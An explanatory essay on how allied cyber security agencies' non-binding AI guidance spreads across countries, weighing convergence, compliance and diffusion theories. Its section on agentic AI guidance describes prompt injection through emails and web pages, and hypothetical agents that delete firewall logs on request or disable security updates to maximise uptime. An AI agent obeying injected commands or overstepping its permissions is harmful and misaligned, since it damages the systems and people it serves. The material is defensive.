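# How allied soft-law guidance spreads AI security norms across jurisdictions

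## What allied guidance on AI security is

Since November 2023, the cyber security agencies of allied countries have jointly published guidance on artificial intelligence that no law requires anyone to follow. Most of the documents explain how to build, buy and run AI systems that resist attack, and the most recent ones also cover attackers who use AI. The regular contributors are agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). Agencies from Germany, Japan, Singapore and about a dozen other countries have contributed to some of the documents.

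Allied guidance on AI security may lead organisations in different countries to deploy AI in more similar and more secure ways, or it may only make official documents resemble each other while the organisations carry on as before. The difference matters to, say, an insurer that wants to run one AI claims system in Sydney, Toronto and London. If the joint texts shape what regulators and large customers expect in all three cities, the insurer can build one set of safeguards and reuse it. If they do not, it faces three separate sets of demands despite the shared vocabulary, and its managers may assume the rules are alike because the documents are. Security also suffers, because an attacker who gets into the least careful office can often reach the others.

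### Soft law and its neighbours

Soft law consists of rules or recommendations that states or agencies agree on without any legal obligation to follow them. It includes declarations by ministers, such as the Home Office's *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026), which has a section on AI and national security. It also includes joint guidance, which is advice that several national agencies publish under their names.

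On a government website, joint guidance can look much like a treaty, regulation, technical standard or certificate, but each works differently. A treaty binds the states that ratify it. A regulation, such as the European Union's AI Act with its cyber security requirements for high-risk AI systems, binds organisations directly, and a regulator can punish those that break it. A technical standard is usually as voluntary as guidance, but a committee at a standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes it, phrasing the requirements so that a tester can check each one. A certificate is an evaluator's confirmation that a named product or organisation has met a standard.

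Threat advisories are the documents most easily confused with guidance, because the same agencies issue both. An advisory reports what particular attackers are doing. On 8 September 2026, for instance, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American agencies warned that Chinese AI companies were copying American models by distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. The warning appears in the NSA's *News & Highlights* beside the joint texts. A single document can also combine advice with references to binding rules. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a 30 November notice from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers intruders who use AI agents to work faster and hit more targets. It refers readers to a binding CISA directive on patching, which federal civilian agencies must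 obey, but CISA can only advise on access rights. Guidance may also become firmer later, when a standards body, a purchasing department or a legislature adopts it.

### The agencies and how they sign

Six officials signed *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a call to action from the Five Eyes cyber security agencies dated 22 June 2026. Five of them work for signals intelligence agencies, whose traditional business is intercepting communications. The Australian Cyber Security Centre is part of the Australian Signals Directorate, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security is part of the Communications Security Establishment, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre is part of the Government Communications Security Bureau, and the British centre of the same name is part of GCHQ. The fifth agency is the NSA. The sixth official signed for CISA, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security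 and is not an intelligence agency. Outside the Five Eyes, the type of agency varies. South Korea's signatory is its National Intelligence Service, while Germany's Federal Office for Information Security is a civilian authority under the interior ministry.

The advice gets some of its weight from the agencies that issue it, which see attacks that companies and ordinary regulators do not. But these agencies generally advise private companies rather than license, inspect or fine them.

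One agency normally leads a text and others co-seal it, which means they add their names and logos. The verbs in the press releases show which role an agency had. In the NSA's *News & Highlights*, the agency's AI Security Center "is releasing" guidance on AI data in May 2025, but the NSA "is joining" CISA on another paper in December 2025. The NSA (2026) announced on 30 April that it was also joining Australia's text on AI agents.

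The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* lists all six agencies as co-authors, so outsiders cannot tell how much each of them wrote. Press reports can also misidentify the lead agency. Werner (2026), in *International Cybersecurity Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on AI and Machine Learning*, credited Canada with leading a paper on AI supply chains. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence* names Australia as the lead and lists Canada among those that joined.

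An agency that co-seals guidance endorses the text but does not promise to change any national rule. It may then republish the text for a home audience, as Canada did in July 2026 when it put the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) on its own website in English and French.

### The documents so far

The first joint text, the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* of November 2023, is aimed mainly at the people who build AI. CISA counts 23 organisations behind it, from 18 countries. These include Chile, Nigeria and, according to Security Magazine's *DHS CISA release joint guidelines for secure AI system development*, every member of the G7. The guidelines' central idea is secure by design, meaning that the maker of a product, rather than its customer, should carry the burden of making it safe. Digital Watch's *US-UK Guidelines for secure AI system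 development* quotes the agencies asking providers to take ownership of their customers' security outcomes and to make security a top business priority. Technology companies contributed to the drafting.

Two months later, Australia led a companion guide for users on the secure use of AI systems, which refers developers to the 2023 guidelines (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2024). CISA (2024) lists most of the guide's partners. The NSA then addressed the group between developers and users, organisations that run AI systems someone else has built. Agencies from all five of the Five Eyes countries took part in that guidance, CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024).

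Later texts each cover one part of the subject. France's cyber security agency, ANSSI, led a paper on weighing AI risks and mapping suppliers. CISA's *AI Data Security* covers the data that developers use to train and operate models, and stresses that the accuracy of AI results depends on that data. A third paper covers operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines.

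| Date | Document | Lead | Countries | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* | UK centre and CISA | 18 | Providers of AI systems |
| Jan 2024 | *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* | Australia | 11 | Organisations that use AI |
| Apr 2024 | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | NSA | 5 | Organisations running AI that others built |
| Feb 2025 | *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* | France | 8 or more | Organisations that rely on AI and its suppliers |
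| May 2025 | *AI Data Security* | NSA | 4 | Organisations that train or operate models |
| Dec 2025 | *Principles for the Secure Integration of AI in Operational Technology* | CISA | 7 | Operators of industrial systems |
| Mar 2026 (as reported) | *AI and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations* | Australia | 8 | Organisations that develop, buy or deploy AI |
| May 2026 | *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Australia | 5 | Government, critical infrastructure, industry |
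| June 2026 | *The AI shift in cyber risk* | No single lead | 5 | Boards and executives |
| Aug 2026 | *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* | Australia | 4 | Heads of security |

The French figure is a minimum, because Digital Watch's *France's ANSSI and international partners advocate risk-based approach for secure AI systems* names seven partners and adds "and others". The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on building trust in artificial intelligence* confirms that Canada took part. The other small counts are more certain. For the guidance on AI data, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom alongside the American agencies, but not Canada. For the guidance on operational technology, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance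 on principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence* adds Germany and the Netherlands to the usual five countries.

The British centre has signed all ten texts, but the American agencies have not. NCSC NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026), the New Zealand edition of the August text, has four co-authors, none of them American. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on opportunities for artificial intelligence in cyber defence* lists the same four. No American agency led a joint AI text in 2026. The group of signatories has shrunk since 2023, though unevenly.

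The table leaves out some related guidance. Australia and New Zealand wrote a guide for small businesses with an Australian business council, according to CADE's *Australia and New Zealand issue guidance on artificial intelligence and cyber security*. Townsend (2026), *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports that American agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents with rogue AI agents in October 2026. No allies co-signed them. In the autumn, the allies' joint work with the NSA turned to other matters. The NSA's *News & Highlights* for September to November lists Australian-led questions for vendors about post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption that should withstand quantum computers.

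The NSA had an Artificial Intelligence Security Center in 2025, but its October 2026 announcement refers to a "Super Intelligence Security Center". CISA's November notice likewise refers to "super intelligence (SI) agents", while the allies still write "AI". If the American agencies keep the new term, the joint texts will lose some of the common wording that is their most visible achievement.

### What the May 2026 guidance asks for

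Of the ten texts, the one on agents bears most directly on how organisations deploy AI now. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts through software tools with little human intervention. The agencies mainly mean agents that developers build by connecting a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, to tools, outside data and a memory.

Prompt injection exploits the fact that a language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can hide commands in an email or a web page, and the model may obey them. A plain chatbot will usually just give a bad answer, but an agent can carry out the hidden command. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the example of a phishing email that causes an agent monitoring an inbox to download malware. Filters on incoming text help,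 but the agencies claim only that such controls "can partially mitigate" many of the common risks.

The agencies therefore rely on an older principle of computer security, least privilege, which means giving a user, program or AI agent only the access its task needs. This limits the damage even when nobody notices the attack. For example, an agent that can read only one person's calendar can leak only that calendar. The agencies describe a calendar bot that breaks this principle because it can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

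They sort the dangers of agents into five groups, each with an invented case.

- Privilege risks come from giving agents too much access. A company lets a purchasing agent into its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow inherits all of its rights, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal, because a trusted agent did everything.
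- Design and configuration risks start in the set-up. A customer support agent relies on permission decisions that it stored at start-up, so it keeps trusting an outside scheduling component after an attacker has taken it over, and the attacker moves on to billing and refunds.
- Behaviour risks arise when an agent does something its owners did not intend. A malicious insider asks a patching agent to install an update and, while it is at it, to "clean up the firewall logs". It does both.
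- Structural risks lie in the connections between agents. A small fault makes several agents pass a task back and forth until the system runs short of resources; false outputs spread, and one agent picks up a malicious tool.
- Accountability risks appear afterwards. Several agents together approve a wrong payment, and nobody can establish which of them caused the error.

The groups overlap. The firewall case is fundamentally a failure of access rights, which the agencies partly acknowledge when they note that the agent's permissions allowed the deletion. An example they mention briefly fits the third group better. In it, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime turns off security updates because they require a restart.

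To address these risks, they recommend more than a hundred practices, most of them a line long. The ones on identity are among the most concrete. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, with its own keys, and operators should keep a register of approved agents and refuse any not on it. Credentials should expire when the job ends. The system should check permission again at every sensitive request, which addresses the support agent's stale decisions.

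The agencies also want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide in advance which actions need a person's consent. Consent should come before any action that could do serious damage or is hard to undo, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. A request to delete logs should wait in quarantine until someone has reviewed it. The agencies want records of tool calls, decisions and changes in access rights, and they want agents to run in compartments where they cannot write to the logs. They concede that agents produce such long and repetitive records that a reviewer may struggle to find anything useful in them. They also recommend deploying in stages, so that an organisation gives an agent little access and autonomy at first, extends both as its evaluations justify it, and withdraws them when something fails.

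The most restrictive advice is in the introduction, which says organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". This fits poorly with the rest of the document. The same introduction notes that agents already support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure, and a later recommendation sets out who should approve an agent's "high stakes actions". The most charitable reading is that the agencies want caution but expect many organisations to go further, and would like those to do so carefully. Even so, readers could quote the document to support either limiting agents to low-risk tasks or using them more widely.

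### The June call to action

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the same six Five Eyes cyber security agencies warned boards and executives that frontier models, the most capable AI systems, would transform attack and defence within months rather than years. They asked leaders to cut unnecessary connections to the outside world, patch faster, deal with unsupported software, tighten access controls and rehearse for incidents. As they wrote, "These actions are not new." The statement is mostly about defending ordinary systems against attackers who use AI, and has little on securing an organisation's own AI.

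National agencies followed up quickly, mostly by repeating the call. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) did so two days later for Canadian organisations. NCSC NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* added that New Zealand's centre was already using frontier models to study the risk and was working to build security into the government's digital purchasing.

The August paper, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), is a sequel of sorts that covers how defenders can use AI themselves. It ends with lists of questions for vendors, which a purchasing team could use unchanged.

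### No reporting, no audit, no sanction

Allied guidance includes no way to check who follows it. The May 2026 guidance does not require organisations to tell any agency whether they have adopted its advice. Its frequent references to auditing mean checks that operators carry out on their own AI agents, and it only recommends outside reviews. The last page offers a telephone number for reporting cyber incidents but does not require anyone to call. The guidance sets no penalty for ignoring it.

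Compliance would be hard to judge in any case. Most of the recommendations, such as "Upskill the organisation to build AI literacy", come with no clear test of whether an organisation has met them. The agencies write that gaps in current methods for evaluating agents can make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security.

In the disclaimer, the agencies describe the material as general, warn readers not to treat it as legal advice, and "accept no responsibility or liability" for losses that result from relying on it. Governments attach such wording to many kinds of publications, so it isn't a sign of bad faith. Following the guidance makes a breach less likely, but the disclaimer means that a company that follows all of it and is still breached has no claim against the agencies, and nothing in the text protects it from claims by its own customers.

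### Two older regimes for comparison

AI guidance is three years old, too new to judge by its own record alone, but two older non-binding regimes have run for decades. One is the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, under which governments accept each other's security certificates for IT products. Laboratories evaluate the products against an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408, also called the Common Criteria. The arrangement is not a treaty. Several agencies that sign AI guidance, including the NSA and Canada's Communications Security Establishment, oversee national certification schemes under it.

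The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central banks and bank supervisors that has met since 1975. It agrees on minimum standards for banks, above all on how much capital a bank must hold against its risks. These standards have no legal force in a country until that country enacts them.

As with allied AI guidance, the Common Criteria and the Basel rules are technical rules for private organisations that work across borders, agreed by specialist officials from several countries, and nobody can compel a government to adopt them. Both have also lasted long enough for their failures to show. The differences are large, and nearly all of them leave AI guidance the weaker. A Common Criteria laboratory examines a fixed version of a product, and the maker gets a certificate that helps to sell it. The agencies point out that an AI agent may act differently on identical prompts, and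 following their advice earns no certificate. Basel rules come down to ratios that a supervisor can calculate, for a limited number of banks that need a licence to operate, and the committee's members review how faithfully the others have put the rules into law. Allied AI guidance is published for anyone to read. If the older regimes changed documents more than behaviour, even with certificates, ratios and supervisors, the prospects for the AI texts are poor. If they did change behaviour, that may be because of those mechanisms, which the AI texts lack.

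## What counts as real convergence

Judging whether an international regime has changed behaviour or only documents requires first deciding what to compare. *Cross-national policy convergence* (Knill, 2005) defines convergence as any increase in similarity between features of a policy across a given set of jurisdictions over a given period. The definition leaves open which features to compare, and in AI security the result depends heavily on that choice. Countries can grow more alike in their official texts, in their binding rules, in what organisations do, or in how well those organisations withstand attacks.

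### Four levels of convergence

Convergence is easiest to check in official texts. The November 2023 guidelines gave 18 countries the same official advice on the day the British NCSC announced them. National editions of the same guidance differ only slightly. In the same passage, the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends adopting AI agents "with security in mind", while the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends doing so "cautiously by carefully assessing its use".

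Binding rules are enforceable laws, regulations and directives. Practice is what organisations actually do, such as the permissions they give their AI agents. Security outcomes are how often attackers succeed and how much damage they do.

*Clarifying Convergence* (Pollitt 2001) draws nearly the same distinction for the business-style reforms that many governments made to their public services from the 1980s onwards. It separates talk, decisions, practice and results, where decisions include any public decision to adopt a technique, not only binding rules. Convergence at one stage need not lead to convergence at the next. Britain adopted a "citizen's charter" in 1991, France followed in 1992, and Belgium and Italy in 1993. The Italian charter had so little effect that the government relaunched it in 1995, and in a 1998 survey most Italians could not remember hearing of it. Similar institutions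 can also work differently. Britain and Germany both set up independent telecommunications regulators, but the two make decisions in very different ways.

In AI security too, convergence at one level doesn't guarantee convergence at another. A country can co-seal guidance without changing its laws. Two countries could pass the same law on agents' access rights, but only one might have the inspectors to check compliance. Even if organisations in both complied, attackers might prefer the richer country, and outcomes would differ. Conversely, practice would converge across countries with different guidance and laws if a large cloud provider began selling agents with narrow permissions by default to customers in all of them.

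Pollitt hypothesises that convergence shrinks sharply at each stage from talk to results, and that researchers tend to overstate it because decisions are the easiest stage to study. Governments publicise decisions, and scholars can collect them from their desks, while studying practice usually takes fieldwork. One project on national audit offices in five European countries found it far easier to compare what the offices said they did than to count how often they used particular techniques. Research that does examine practice can reach different conclusions. *Not everything that moves must converge*, a study of school reform, tested indicators of how education systems use performance data and found no global convergence on any of the policies concerned.

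### Harmonisation, diffusion, compliance and a general rise

Harmonisation means deliberately aligning rules. Knill uses the word only for cases in which international law obliges countries to apply what they have negotiated, and by that standard allied AI guidance is not harmonisation. It is closer to what Knill calls transnational communication, in which countries influence each other only by exchanging information. Convergence can also happen without any contact, because countries with the same problem may independently reach the same answer. This could be happening in AI security, since prompt injection works the same way everywhere.

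Diffusion is the spread of a policy from one place to another. Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up, then slowing again as fewer potential adopters remain. *Transnational diffusion*, a review of research on the subject, treats diffusion as the process behind such a curve and convergence as one possible result. Guidance could spread to every cyber security agency in the world and still leave national rules as different as before if each agency rewrote it to suit local law.

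Compliance means that behaviour matches a stated rule. Two banks can both comply with a minimum standard even if one barely meets it and the other goes far beyond it. Organisations can also converge on breaking a rule. If every company in three countries gave its AI agents administrator rights, their practice would be the same, but none of them would be following the guidance.

Finally, standards can rise everywhere while the gaps between countries stay the same. This would improve security, but an insurer with offices in Sydney, Toronto and London would still face the same differences between them. Evidence that allied guidance makes organisations more secure therefore doesn't show that it makes them more alike, or vice versa.

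### The selection argument

If a survey found that most organisations in the signatory countries follow the guidance, that would not necessarily mean the agencies deserve the credit. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) gives reason for caution about drawing conclusions from high compliance. It responds to scholars who had found that states generally keep their agreements with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters little.

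1. States choose their agreements from a huge range of possible ones, and rarely spend effort negotiating an agreement that they expect members to keep breaking.
2. Some agreements are deeper than others. The depth of an agreement is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.
3. Where each state would like the others to cooperate while it cheats, deeper agreements bring larger benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits do.
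4. A deep agreement of this kind therefore holds only if cheating brings a punishment that costs the cheat at least as much as it gained.
5. States are often unwilling or unable to pay the costs of punishing each other, so most of the agreements they sign are shallow.

A high rate of compliance may therefore show only that the agreements required little. Downs and colleagues compare this to a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in one that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds few in either place. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler, which a count of mistakes would not show.

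A two-country model illustrates the third and fourth premises. Without cooperation, each country would charge a 100 per cent tariff. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5 per cent, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to make both comply. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on assumptions about how governments value trade and the future, but the finding that larger cuts need longer retaliation depends on them less.

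The evidence for the fifth premise is more mixed. SALT II, a Soviet-American arms treaty, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them. World trade agreements did become more demanding, but members also made retaliation against violators nearly automatic. The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War, however, made large cuts without strong enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that such agreements exist, but doubt that these treaties were as deep as they look, because the Soviet system that would have built the weapons was collapsing anyway.

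The argument needs some adjustment for AI guidance, because co-sealing involves no promise and so there is no state compliance to measure. Selection can still operate when the text is written, since the easiest advice to agree on is advice that every agency already gives. Least privilege, for example, is decades old. The guidance is therefore shallow for the agencies, but following it would be a large change for a company that has let its AI agents move freely through its systems. Depth has to be measured by how far organisations move from what they would otherwise have done, which the list of signatures does not show.

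### Replies from expertise, reputation and persuasion

Downs and colleagues criticise what they call the managerial school, which holds that a model of cheating and punishment misses some of the ways agreements work. Its best-known members, Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, see most violations as problems to solve together rather than offences. "Persuasion and argument are the principal motors of this process," they write.

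One reply is that negotiations may change what officials believe, and so change what a state "would have done anyway." Knill lists joint problem-solving in expert networks among the causes of convergence, and drafting AI guidance brings together such a network. On this view, the early cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals are weaker evidence against the Montreal Protocol's influence than they seem, since governments may have acted on what they learned in the talks. This is a fair objection to measuring a treaty's effect only from ratification, but showing that the talks persuaded governments would require evidence from inside them.

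Another concerns reputation. Chayes and Chayes argue that a state that expects others to discover a violation has less to gain from it, even if no sanction follows. Organisations care about reputation too. Pollitt draws on sociologists who found that organisations unsure what to do tend to copy those that seem to lead the field, and that professions pass norms on to their members. A head of security who ignored advice bearing the logos of six agencies might have to justify that decision to the board after a breach. But reputation depends on what others can see, and outsiders can see a policy document more easily than an agent's permissions.

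The managerial school also holds that most violations come from vague rules, lack of capacity, or changes beyond a government's control, and that help therefore works better than punishment. Downs and colleagues respond with cases of deliberate cheating. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, for instance, Japan and Italy each built a cruiser about a fifth larger than announced. They add that openness matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes, which is a form of enforcement.

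The managerial account probably fits AI agents better than it fits warships. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe an email assistant that can write to any inbox, and note that organisations often grant such broad permissions at the design stage and overlook the problem. A company gains little from this excess access, so good advice could be enough to end it. But in the agencies' hypothetical example of a purchasing agent, the company grants broad access deliberately, "to reduce friction". Narrow permissions mean more set-up work and more interruptions for approval, while customers and suppliers bear some of the cost of a breach. In such cases, persuasion faces the same obstacle as an unenforced tariff treaty, because companies benefit from not complying. The disagreement therefore depends on how much bad practice comes from ignorance and how much from convenience,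 which only evidence from organisations can settle.

### Mock compliance

Mock compliance means adopting a standard on paper while practice stays the same. The political economist Andrew Walter developed the idea while studying East Asia after the financial crisis of 1997–98, when governments there promised to adopt international standards for banking, accounting and corporate governance. *When do governments implement voluntary codes and standards?* (Walter, 2004) distinguishes formal compliance, which outsiders can observe, from real compliance, which they often cannot.

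A standard can fail at four points on its way into practice. The legislature may refuse to pass it. The government may choose not to apply it strictly once it has passed, which Walter calls regulatory forbearance. The officials in charge may lack the skill, money or will to carry it out, or private firms may evade it. The last three are hard to tell apart from outside, and a government under pressure has an interest in blaming its officials or firms for its own forbearance.

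Walter predicts that governments will comply with a standard formally but not in practice when compliance is both expensive for private firms and hard for outsiders to check. To test this, he compared the International Monetary Fund (IMF) standard for publishing economic data with international accounting standards. The data standard costs firms almost nothing, and the IMF posts on a public website whether each country meets it. The accounting standards cost firms a great deal, and even experts struggle to judge how well a country follows them. At the end of 2003, eight of the ten major East Asian economies met the data standard and none had fully adopted the accounting standards. The contrast supports the part of the theory about cost better than the part about concealment, because a country that has openly not adopted a standard is not pretending to follow it.

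Other evidence is more directly about concealment. The IMF and World Bank offered to assess how well countries followed the standards, but participation and publication were voluntary. By February 2004, China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand had published no assessments. This does not prove they had something to hide, since many countries elsewhere had not published any either, but it fit poorly with the public commitments that most governments in the region had made. Walter's later book on Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand, *Governing Finance*, found varying degrees of "cosmetic" or "mock" compliance, and related the pattern to the depth of the crisis and to features such as family ownership of firms. Carney (2011), in *Financial Regulatory Harmonization in East Asia*, wrote more bluntly that in corporate governance those involved "generally feign compliance". There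 are further cases in bank capital rules.

Walter's two conditions both seem to hold for AI agents. Narrow permissions take effort, and only somebody with access to a company's systems can see what its agents may do. But mock compliance also requires outside pressure. The governments in Walter's study were trying to satisfy investors and lenders, whereas a company that dislikes the allied guidance can, for now, ignore it. The risk of pretence will grow when customers, insurers or purchasing departments start sending questionnaires, because a company can then win business by ticking a box marked "least privilege". Walter argues that financial crises widened the gap between formal and real compliance because they raised the outside pressure on governments and banks just when the standards had become more expensive to meet. A run of serious AI incidents might widen the gap for companies in the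 same way.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose researchers survey organisations that use AI agents in three signatory countries, A, B and C, and in one non-signatory, D. They ask whether each organisation restricts its agents to least privilege, just before the guidance appears and again a year later.

| Country | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
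|---|---|---|---|
| A (signatory) | 20 | 40 | +20 |
| B (signatory) | 35 | 50 | +15 |
| C (signatory) | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Mean of A, B and C | 35 | 50 | +15 |
| D (non-signatory) | 30 | 41 | +11 |

The mean across the signatories rose by 15 points. If the answers are true, agents in those countries are now better restricted on average. But the mean alone doesn't show whether the countries have become more alike or whether the guidance contributed to the increase.

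The gap between the highest and lowest signatories narrowed from 30 points to 20, and the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the mean, fell from 12.2 points to 8.2. Knill calls a fall in variation sigma-convergence, and distinguishes it from three other measures. Beta-convergence means that laggards catch up, as A did by gaining twice as much as C. Gamma-convergence means a change in the countries' ranking, and there was none. Delta-convergence means that countries move closer to a model. If the model is a country in which every organisation restricts its agents, the average distance fell from 65 points to 50.

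These measures can give different results for the same data. If A, B and C had each gained 15 points, the gaps between them would have stayed the same and the standard deviation would still be 12.2, but delta-convergence would show the same improvement as before. The standard deviation divided by the mean, another common measure, would fall from 0.35 to 0.24 only because the mean had risen. A researcher who used delta-convergence or this ratio could report convergence when there had only been a general rise.

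A difference-in-differences estimate compares the change among the signatories with the change in D:

(50 − 35) − (41 − 30) = 15 − 11 = 4 points

Most of the improvement also happened in a country whose agency never signed, perhaps because software makers changed their default settings. The guidance can account for at most the remaining 4 points, and only if the signatories would otherwise have improved at D's pace. The selection argument gives a reason to doubt that assumption. Suppose a survey a year before the first had found 28 per cent in the signatories and 27 per cent in D. The signatories would then already have been gaining 7 points a year to D's 3, and their lead would have grown by the same 4 points before the guidance as after it, leaving no estimated effect.

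The estimate could also be too low. Anyone in D can download the guidance, and a multinational may apply it in all its offices, so the guidance may account for part of D's 11 points. With fresh random samples of 200 organisations per country in each round, the standard error of the estimate is about 5.5 points, so the survey could not distinguish an effect of 4 points from no effect. The estimate also does not explain why the spread narrowed. To investigate that, the researchers would need data from several non-signatories to see whether the gaps among them had narrowed too.

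Even a large, precise estimate would only measure what organisations said they did. Suppose inspectors had also examined the live permissions of agents in the signatory countries and found that 30 per cent of organisations enforced least privilege before the guidance and 32 per cent after. The gap between stated and actual practice would then have grown from 5 points to 18, and most of the apparent progress would be mock compliance.

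### Four tests for evidence

Evidence that allied guidance has changed how organisations deploy AI should pass four tests.

1. It needs a baseline, meaning a measurement from before the guidance appeared, and preferably two, so that researchers can see the existing trend. Agents are so new that many organisations had none to restrict when the earlier AI texts came out, which makes early baselines scarce.
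2. It needs a comparison group that the guidance reached less or later. Non-signatory countries are the obvious choice, though an imperfect one because the texts are public. Industries that a particular text does not address may serve as well.
3. It needs a measure of practice rather than stated policy, such as inspected permissions, technical logs or independent tests. Surveys in which companies describe themselves are weaker evidence, especially when a customer or insurer may see the answers.
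4. It needs a plausible link to the guidance. Wider use of least privilege is a poor sign of influence, because the principle is so much older than the guidance. A more distinctive practice, such as holding an agent's request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, would be better evidence, as would a purchasing contract that cites one of the joint texts by name.

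## How non-binding guidance spreads across borders

A joint text starts to matter abroad when officials, standards writers or companies that did not help write it act on it. Research on diffusion suggests why they might. *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (2006), by Beth Simmons, Frank Dobbin and Geoffrey Garrett, tries to explain why so many governments opened their markets and held competitive elections within a few decades of one another. It defines diffusion narrowly, as cases in which one government's choices depend systematically on other governments' earlier choices, and sorts the explanations into four mechanisms.

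- Coercion: a powerful state or lender changes what a policy costs, for instance by attaching conditions to a loan.
- Competition: governments adopt a policy to avoid losing investment or export orders to countries that already have it.
- Learning: officials change their minds about a policy after watching it work, or fail, elsewhere.
- Emulation: governments copy a policy because respected countries or experts treat it as the proper thing to do, whether or not anyone has shown that it works.

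Any of the four can leave two countries with the same text, so a shared text is poor evidence of how it got there.

AI security guidance spreads across borders in several ways. Agencies learn from trusted peers and imitate them. Customers put market pressure on companies. Large buyers, above all governments, write conditions into contracts, which is a mild kind of coercion. Any of these can lead to hardening, in which advice becomes a technical standard or a law.

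### Officials who deal directly with each other

Anne-Marie Slaughter, in *A New World Order* (2004), described regulators, judges and legislators who work directly with their foreign counterparts instead of going through foreign ministries. Their networks share information, help members enforce national law and make their rules more alike. She thought much of this cooperation depended on reputation, since an official who wants a colleague's help next year has a reason to be reliable now. Kal Raustiala, in *The Architecture of International Cooperation* (2002), gave more weight to regulators' power and the number of adopters. Regulators with big markets and large staffs, especially American ones, export their rules to smaller agencies, and each new adopter makes the rules more attractive to the next.

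Pierre-Hugues Verdier was more skeptical in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), arguing that regulators answer to politicians and industries at home, not to the network. They cooperate easily when everyone gains from having the same rule and nobody gains from breaking it. When a rule costs one country's firms more than another's, or tempts members to cheat, a network that cannot monitor or punish them can do little.

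On Verdier's account, shared names for attacks should spread more easily than narrow permissions for AI agents, even when both appear in the same AI document, because the names burden nobody and companies find the permissions inconvenient.

Most of the regulators in this literature also have the power to make domestic rules. A securities commission can often turn an agreed text into a rule by itself, but a cyber agency needs another body to give its advice force. In the best-documented case, a ministry did this first and then a standards body.

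### Learning from trusted peers

Agencies read each other's work before they sign joint guidance. The UK NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published jointly in November 2023, lists as further reading a German paper on attacks against machine learning, a Singaporean testing toolkit and an Australian introduction to AI. Agencies from all three countries co-sealed the guidelines.

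Singapore's experience suggests that borrowing goes both ways. In October 2024 its Cyber Security Agency published *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems*, which follow a life cycle similar to the joint text's and reuse some of its headings, such as "Release AI responsibly", but add a final stage on disposing of data and models at the end of a system's life. The British draft code of May 2024 had no principle on disposal, but the final version of January 2025 did, and the UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* includes the Singaporean guidelines among its sources. The principle may have come from Singapore, though respondents to the British consultation could also have suggested it.

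This is learning only in a loose sense. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett use the term for officials seeing what a policy achieved elsewhere, and nobody has yet published such results for AI security guidance. In May 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners were still urging researchers to develop better tests for AI agents and share the findings. So far, agencies can mainly learn from each other how attackers work and what other agencies advise.

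### Imitation

Guidance can spread by imitation without evidence that it works. An agency with two AI specialists can reasonably assume that a text from the Five Eyes is better than anything it would write on its own, and signing requires little of it. The same reasoning applies to companies. When the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) urged organisations in July to read the joint text on agents, it introduced the text as Five Eyes guidance. A busy head of security can learn from that label who backs the advice, but not how well it works.

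A small country that copies sound advice is better off than one that improvises, since a safeguard doesn't have to be original to work. But copying spreads mistakes and poorly suited advice as easily as good advice, and each new signature looks like independent confirmation when the signatory has only deferred to the others.

### Market pressure

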